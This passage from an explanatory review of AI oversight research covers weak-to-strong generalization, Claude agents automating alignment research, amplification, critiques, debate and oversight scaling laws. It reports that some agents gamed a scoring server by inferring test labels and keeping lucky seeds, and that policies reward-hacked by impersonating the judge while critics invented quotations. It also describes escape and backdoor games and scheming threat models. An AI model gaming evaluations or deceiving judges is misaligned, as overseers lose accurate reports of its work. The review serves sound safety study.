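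The paper's theory covers linear regression on fixed features. It assumes that both models' features can express the right answer, and that the student's features separate animal from background more cleanly than the supervisor's. If the two shares, η_u and η_ℓ, are equal, the student beats its supervisor once it has enough labels, but if they differ, it may not, even with unlimited labels. When the two models represent backgrounds very differently, the extra error grows in proportion to (η_u − η_ℓ)², so a gap of 30 percentage points adds nine times as much error as a gap of 10.

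In experiments on four image collections, students outperformed a biased supervisor when their own data had the same imbalance, but by less as their data became more balanced. This is probably because a supervisor trained on few images of cows in deserts labels them badly, so a balanced set, which has more of these images, contains more bad labels. Liu and colleagues then retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a training objective that tolerates wrong labels. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. With a biased supervisor, however, the method works partly by dropping many of the unusual examples.

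Larger shifts can eliminate the benefit. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained AlexNet on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones to train a stronger student. The student was less accurate than AlexNet on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. On wildlife, medical and satellite images from new places or times, students recovered an average of 1.8 per cent of the gap, compared with about 61 per cent on ordinary photographs.

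The effect was much weaker in a test on language. Recovery was 22 per cent when supervisors trained to judge helpfulness were asked to judge harmlessness, and 23 per cent when the supervisors had been trained on harmlessness. However, the students in the first group had three times as many training examples, which may have hidden some of the effect.

Jeon and colleagues' remedy uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains on examples where they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without seeing any correct answers. With three supervisors, recovery on the three shifted image sets rose to 16 per cent, which still leaves most of the gap. Reweighting also can't correct mistakes that all the supervisors share.

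### Claude agents work on the problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents find better methods for training a model on a weaker model's labels. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap.

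Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each from a different, loosely worded starting idea. They ran their own experiments, shared findings and submitted predictions to a server that returned the score. Their best method reached 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. When the agents were not given separate starting ideas, they soon converged on similar approaches and reached a little under three times the human result.

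Many of their methods relied on what the student already knew. One method, which scored 0.93, used Contrast-Consistent Search to find a direction in the student's activations that might track the better reply, and gave more weight to examples where this direction and the supervisor favored the same reply. It then adjusted the student to pick the same reply regardless of the order in which the two appeared.

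The comparison with the researchers is uneven because the researchers had far fewer hours and tuned existing methods. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect using the test set in their search. Some retrained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the set-up. The 0.97 may still be somewhat inflated because it is the best of many attempts.

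The team then applied two of the methods to new tasks, changing only their settings. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in checking mathematics and 0.47 in checking code, about twice the human result on code. These results are hard to explain by luck on the chat test set. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but reduced performance on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's reliance on the student's untrained predictions, which were much poorer for code.

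### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of helpfulness preferences. The method prompts the untrained student to choose the better of two replies, using several wordings of the question, and measures how strongly the student favors each reply. It combines this measurement with an estimate of how often the supervisor errs on such examples, replaces each label with a probability, and retrains. The method had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small Qwen models. On Sonnet 4, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

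Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective method", but by the research post's own figures, the method that scored 0.97 was more effective. The trial didn't test that method, so how it would have done is unknown. The post also gives no Performance Gap Recovered for Sonnet 4, so the 0.5 points can't be compared with the gain that correct labels would have brought.

According to Wen and colleagues, the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they had it answer with a single token, A or B, without reasoning first. This explanation is plausible, and repeating the trial with reasoning would test it. It also resembles the failure on code, where the student's judgement was too poor for a method to build on. Even if the explanation is right, the method depended on a condition that the small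 models happened to meet, and its score on those models did not indicate that a larger model might fail to meet it.

The researchers ran into a version of the problem the study was meant to help solve. The agents raised an automatic score on a small task almost to the maximum, but a method that scored well brought no measurable benefit in the setting where Anthropic would want to use it. A test of one method on one production model is weak evidence about others, but the researchers draw a similar lesson. They found that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given, and they recommend searching on several datasets at once.

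### Searching on several benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied that advice to a different problem in an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception, yielding to jailbreaks, and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. The score came from benchmarks, so no weak supervisor was involved.

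For each failure, the agents trained a small open model and tried to improve three to five benchmarks together. The score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement achieved on each benchmark. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 have an average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score well. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

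For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not known about. The researchers then applied a selected method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. When they let agents optimise a single benchmark instead, the result did not generalize. That comparison is better evidence that using several benchmarks helps than the contrast with April, because the two studies differ in task, agents and the size of the jump. The larger models had at most about 14 billion weights, so the test was much easier than moving from a small open model to a production one.

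Chen and colleagues also worked on a production-scale model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on automated safety audits. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. The agent searched directly on the model it was meant to improve, so the run shows that such a search can work on a large model but does not test whether a method found on a small one carries over. The same kind of audit both guided the search and measured the result. Such a search also depends on an audit that can detect the failure. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents would have nothing to optimise if nobody had learned to measure a failure.

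## Oversight by decomposition, critique and debate

Scalable oversight aims to improve the labels, whereas weak-to-strong generalization aims to get good results from poor ones. In scalable oversight, the evaluator usually gets help from AI assistants that improve as the models do. These assistants may take over parts of the evaluation, point out faults, or debate each other in front of a judge.

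### Splitting the work

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018, based on the idea that a person who can't answer a large question may still be able to divide it. Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether the hospital's appointment system is ready to install. The reviewer breaks this into smaller questions, such as what happens when two clerks save at the same moment. Copies of an AI model each answer one, and the reviewer combines the answers. Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues write this amplified system as Amp(H, W), where H is the human and W is the model. A stronger model then learns to give the combined answer directly. This model replaces W in the next round, so the reviewer has better help and can take on a larger question.

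Amplification addresses evaluator error on work that is too big for one person to check, and on long tasks it produces intermediate answers that someone can score. But the stronger model learns whatever Amp(H, W) produces, including its mistakes, and repeats them when it assists in the next round. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest adding noise to the labels, in the hope that the stronger model learns something more robust than an imitation of Amp(H, W). Amplification also requires a question that can be divided into parts, which the earlier question of whether another team could safely change the hospital's software can't be.

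Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses assistants to produce a reward instead of an answer to imitate. Developers first train the assistants on evaluation tasks that people can judge, such as finding an input that breaks a function. People then use these assistants to compare outputs on a harder task. A reward model learns from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains a new policy against it. That policy can then help people evaluate an even harder task.

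Because the new policy isn't limited to copying, it can find solutions that neither the reviewer nor the assistants would have produced. Recursive reward modelling can also reduce evaluator error, but each level adds another proxy that can be exploited in training. An assistant that has learned to please reviewers may describe a program in a way that makes it easy to approve, and the next reward model will learn from those approvals. The method also doesn't fix credit assignment, because even a well-informed reviewer gives the whole program a single score.

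Researchers can test both methods by "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra described in 2021 and Samuel Bowman and colleagues formalised in 2022. Non-experts use a model to work on questions they can't answer reliably alone, and the researchers compare their answers with those of experts. The confirmation-bias study described earlier had a similar design, and its participants did about as well as if they had accepted every answer unread, so access to a capable assistant is not enough to make non-experts answer reliably.

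A deceptive model could behave well on test questions and badly elsewhere. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe a harsher test for this case, in which a red team supplies models built to undermine the oversight method and the method's developers must show that it still works.

Splitting a question also multiplies the chances of a mistake. Suppose the verdict on the hospital system depends on 50 independent sub-judgements, and the reviewer gets each one wrong 2 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one is wrong is

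1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64.

Having three reviewers vote on every part would cut this to about 6 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but it would triple the work.

### Critiques

A critic is an AI model that reads an output and identifies its faults, so a reviewer doesn't have to search a whole program for them. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and Nat McAleese and colleagues found the same for model-written code in 2024. The critiques also described problems that weren't there. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced work that was harder to criticise, so it wasn't obvious that critics would improve fast enough to find the flaws in that work.

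*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote a solution, and a critic running on the same model stated whether it agreed and why. Both could add arguments before a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, only the writer argued its case. The judges' score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

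The table shows the gain from adding the critic. The last column shows how often, among correct verdicts, the judge had independently checked the solution instead of summarising what it had been told.

| Writer and critic / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked for itself, without → with a critic, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 → 98 |
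| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100 → 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82 → 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 → 53 |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero. In the three successful pairs, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed its rejection rate for correct ones. Catching wrong solutions is the more useful correction for training, because approving one rewards the model for its mistake.

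Every model in the study was better at checking solutions than at writing them, even in the pairs where the critic made no difference. So the usual argument that checking is easier than solving doesn't predict when critiques will help. According to Elasky and colleagues, critiques help only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge verifies the critic's claims. That is plausible, but both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell from the study which one matters more. The researchers also derived the conditions from the same five pairs that the conditions are meant to explain.

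Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message. Leaving out the later arguments changed at most 6 per cent of verdicts in the successful pairs. A developer who only needs to label finished work could therefore ask for a single critique. A critique can reduce evaluator error, but not when both the critic and the judge overlook the fault.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models through debate. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so the researchers hoped that honest argument would be the best strategy.

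Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from code review. One model submits a large change to a program, and its opponent objects that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the organization using the program, such as a hospital, runs a different version of the library. A person can then settle the dispute by checking the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

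This narrowing changes the earlier arithmetic. If each round halves the disputed part, six rounds are enough to get from 50 sub-claims to one. A judge who rules once per round, and is wrong 2 per cent of the time, makes at least one mistake in

1 − 0.98^6 = 11 per cent

of debates, compared with 64 per cent when judging every part. But this only works if the debaters find the flawed branch. If one of the 50 sub-claims is false and the opponent has to guess which, it will pick the right one only 2 per cent of the time.

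Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate did help when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. A study led by Zachary Kenton in the same year found smaller and less consistent benefits when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Some of the gain when the passage was hidden may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

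#### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical topics, such as whether "mirror life" raises safety concerns. Each participant first chose one of two statements, then read a debate about them and chose again. The study collected 507 human judgements across all conditions.

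The share of people who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. A single AI adviser arguing for one side made no significant difference (51.3 to 48.8 per cent). The improvement with debate is encouraging, but the final score of 53 out of 92, up from 38, isn't clearly better than the 46 or so expected from guessing. The 9-point difference between the two groups at the end could also be chance. The strongest finding is that debates moved people from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse.

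When AI models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Their AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to gain from debate.

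Using several judges helped in some cases. Combining people's choices after a debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate first did not raise it further. In panels of copies of the same AI model, judges with the right answer gave way to a wrong majority more often than judges with the wrong answer gave way to a right one. Making these panels reach a consensus lowered their accuracy.

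Debate also leaves people open to persuasion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people judging detective stories. Slanted presentation, such as jargon or padding, shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

#### Debate as a training signal

Testing a judge on finished debates doesn't show whether its verdicts stay reliable once a model trains on them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training.

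In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour. In debate, the same policy also learned to act as a critic, arguing against the solution before the vote. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the writer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

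The baseline soon showed reward hacking, as its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Under debate, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent. The baseline reached 72.6 per cent and training on correct answers reached 77.3, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between them.

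The stability matters more than the small gain of 2 points, because without known answers a developer can't tell when to stop training. Some of the stability may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on the critic. But slower training doesn't fully explain the difference in behaviour, because the late debate solutions didn't show the baseline's hacking behaviours, apart from some shortcuts and occasional claims that a problem was flawed.

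Debate also created a new way to exploit the judge. When critiques had no length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing very long ones. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle error. They think that unless developers restrict the players, the players will probably exploit the judge. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the writer reply made the weak judge's verdicts more reliable, even though the replies became more aggressive.

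A reply gives the judge some protection against bluffing, which Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to do. Elasky and colleagues' finding that a single critique gives nearly all the benefit seems to conflict with the value of replies, but they measured verdicts on debates between models that were not being trained to win. Training the critic also seems to have mattered, since critics that stayed fixed did no better than the baseline in preliminary runs.

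Kenton and colleagues also tested how easily a critic can learn to help a judge. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for that, but it learned only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So a model may be able to recognise an error but fail to convince the judge of it, which limits how much a poor judge can gain from better critics.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

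A dishonest debater can exploit the narrowing process by making an argument whose flaw is too hard to locate. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020, after it appeared in debate experiments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges, and states for each range that it contains no factor. One of these ten statements is false. The honest opponent knows this but can't tell which one, so it has to dispute one at random. If it picks a true statement, the dishonest debater wins.

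In prover-estimator debate, one model, the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims, and its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely they are to be true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimated probability is too high or too low. That sub-claim becomes the subject of the next round, and a person judges the sub-claim in the last round. The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but loses the same amount if the error is in the other direction.

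In the prime-number case, the estimator can reject the overall claim without knowing where the flaw is, by stating that exactly one of the ten statements is false and giving each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks a range and says that 90 per cent is too low. In a simplified one-round version, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so its average gain is zero. To gain on average, it would need some information about where the factor is, which it doesn't have.

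Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average gain to a small margin without using much more compute than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win if it knows the answers to its sub-claims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ·ε chance of changing.

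The 50-part verdict on the hospital system is very unstable because it needs every sub-claim to be true. Its ρ is therefore 50, and a 2 per cent chance of error in each part could overturn the verdict every time, if exactly one part were always wrong. By contrast, if two thirds of studies find a drug effective, many of them would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion that most do. Here ρ is only 4, and the same 2 per cent gives at most an 8 per cent chance of a different conclusion. Debates of this kind therefore suit conclusions with plenty of overlapping support. The method rejects arguments that are correct but fragile, which is safe but wastes good work.

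The guarantees are less practical than they may sound. The estimator's computing cost includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each split. That is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1) for d levels of splitting. With ρ at 4 and five levels, this is 1/4096, a very faint training signal. The proof also assumes that the person who settles the final sub-claim is right. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which three researchers found and corrected before joining the paper.)

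### Larger capability gaps

Oversight might work when the judge is slightly weaker than the model and fail when it is much weaker. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this with four games in which one model tries to escape oversight and another tries to stop it. In one game the overseer judges a debate, and in another it looks for a backdoor in a program. The other two are Mafia, where players try to identify a secret killer, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company.

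The researchers used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has rating E_G and its opponent E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A player has an even chance of winning against an equally rated opponent and about a 9 per cent chance against one rated 400 points higher. Skill at a particular game may rise more slowly than general ability, so Engels and colleagues fitted the relationship separately for each game. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the backdoor game, attackers gained more from extra ability than overseers did, mainly because they wrote more backdoors that worked rather than because they hid them better.

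They then estimated the chance of success for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every link has to succeed, so three links with an 80 per cent chance each give only a 51 per cent chance overall. With the best number of links and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for the backdoor game and 9.4 per cent for the escape game.

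Debate's 51.7 per cent is far higher than the figures for the other games, but it is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. The absolute figures are also unreliable as forecasts because the researchers told the models to deceive, measured general ability with ratings from a public chat website, and used models that are now old. The more lasting lesson is that the outcome depends on whether overseers or their opponents benefit more from added ability. Developers could measure that for their own oversight methods before relying on a chain of overseers.

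### Judging the parts and recombining them

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can determine whether a new model is safe to use. They first object that some sub-tasks will be as fuzzy as the original task. Suppose researchers deliberately train a small model to deceive people, then test a method for catching it. Somebody has to decide how far the result applies to a different, more capable model, and experts may disagree. Debate and amplification rely on a person being able to give a clear and correct answer at the bottom of every branch. Splitting the task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has shown how often this is true of alignment research.

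Their second objection concerns combining the answers. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Before reading them, a developer puts the probability of scheming at 50 per cent. A harmless model would be certain to produce the favourable result in each paper, while a scheming one would have a 50 per cent chance of doing so. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 per cent.

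Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, every paper would have reported a favourable result anyway. The probability of scheming is then about 9 per cent, roughly 90 times as high, and ten more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it. The safety assessment would be badly wrong even if every individual finding were sound.

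This objection is stronger than the first, because better judgement of each part doesn't fix it. A debate that follows one branch may never reach the shared theory, since no single paper's conclusion depends on how many others use it. A critic could raise the problem directly by objecting to the calculation instead of to a paper. But the judge would then have to estimate how the papers depend on one another, which is another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. Prover-estimator debate lets the estimator give joint probabilities for related sub-claims, but the honest prover's guarantee still requires a stable argument, which evidence that depends on one doubtful theory may not provide.

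Bowkis and colleagues propose several lines of research. One is to test how well AI agents predict sets of related events, to measure directly whether they can combine correlated evidence. Another is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative results. These results would be scored by how accurately a second agent could predict the original papers' conclusions from them alone. People would have less to read and fewer dependencies to work out, but they would have to trust that the selection left out nothing important.

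They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for the errors with AI assistance. The expert-judged tasks they propose for studying training proxies could show how much each oversight method helps non-experts. Such experiments would show which errors go undetected, at least for problems that some people can already judge.

### Where the effort should go

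If evaluators approve bad work because they miss its faults, critics are probably the best method to try first. Elasky and colleagues' two conditions suggest first checking, on hard cases with known answers, whether the critic beats the unaided judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Where judges miss the same faults, a different kind of judge is likely to help more than another copy of the same one.

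To limit proxy exploitation, developers would need to keep measuring the judge's accuracy on new outputs throughout training and, if they use debate, train the critic along with the policy. They would also need to check whether the critic's arguments mislead the judge. Some of the budget should go to a stronger judge, since using one kept the share of wrongly given credit from growing in the rubric experiments described earlier.

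Judging finished work more accurately does little to fix poor credit assignment. The part of amplification that helps here is splitting a long task into parts, which can then be scored separately, as with step-level rewards.

When a model has learned the wrong rule, developers need to use the same methods differently. A modest number of reliable labels may correct the rule, so developers could use a slow and expensive process, with experts, several critics and a full debate, on the cases where the intended rule and the wrong one disagree, instead of spreading the effort thinly over every output. Those cases are hard to identify, but critics could help by looking for inputs on which two plausible rules give different answers.

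No oversight method can make a model succeed at a task beyond its ability. But critics that catch unfinished work can stop training from rewarding the model for hiding its failure, and show the customer which parts of the hospital system still don't work.
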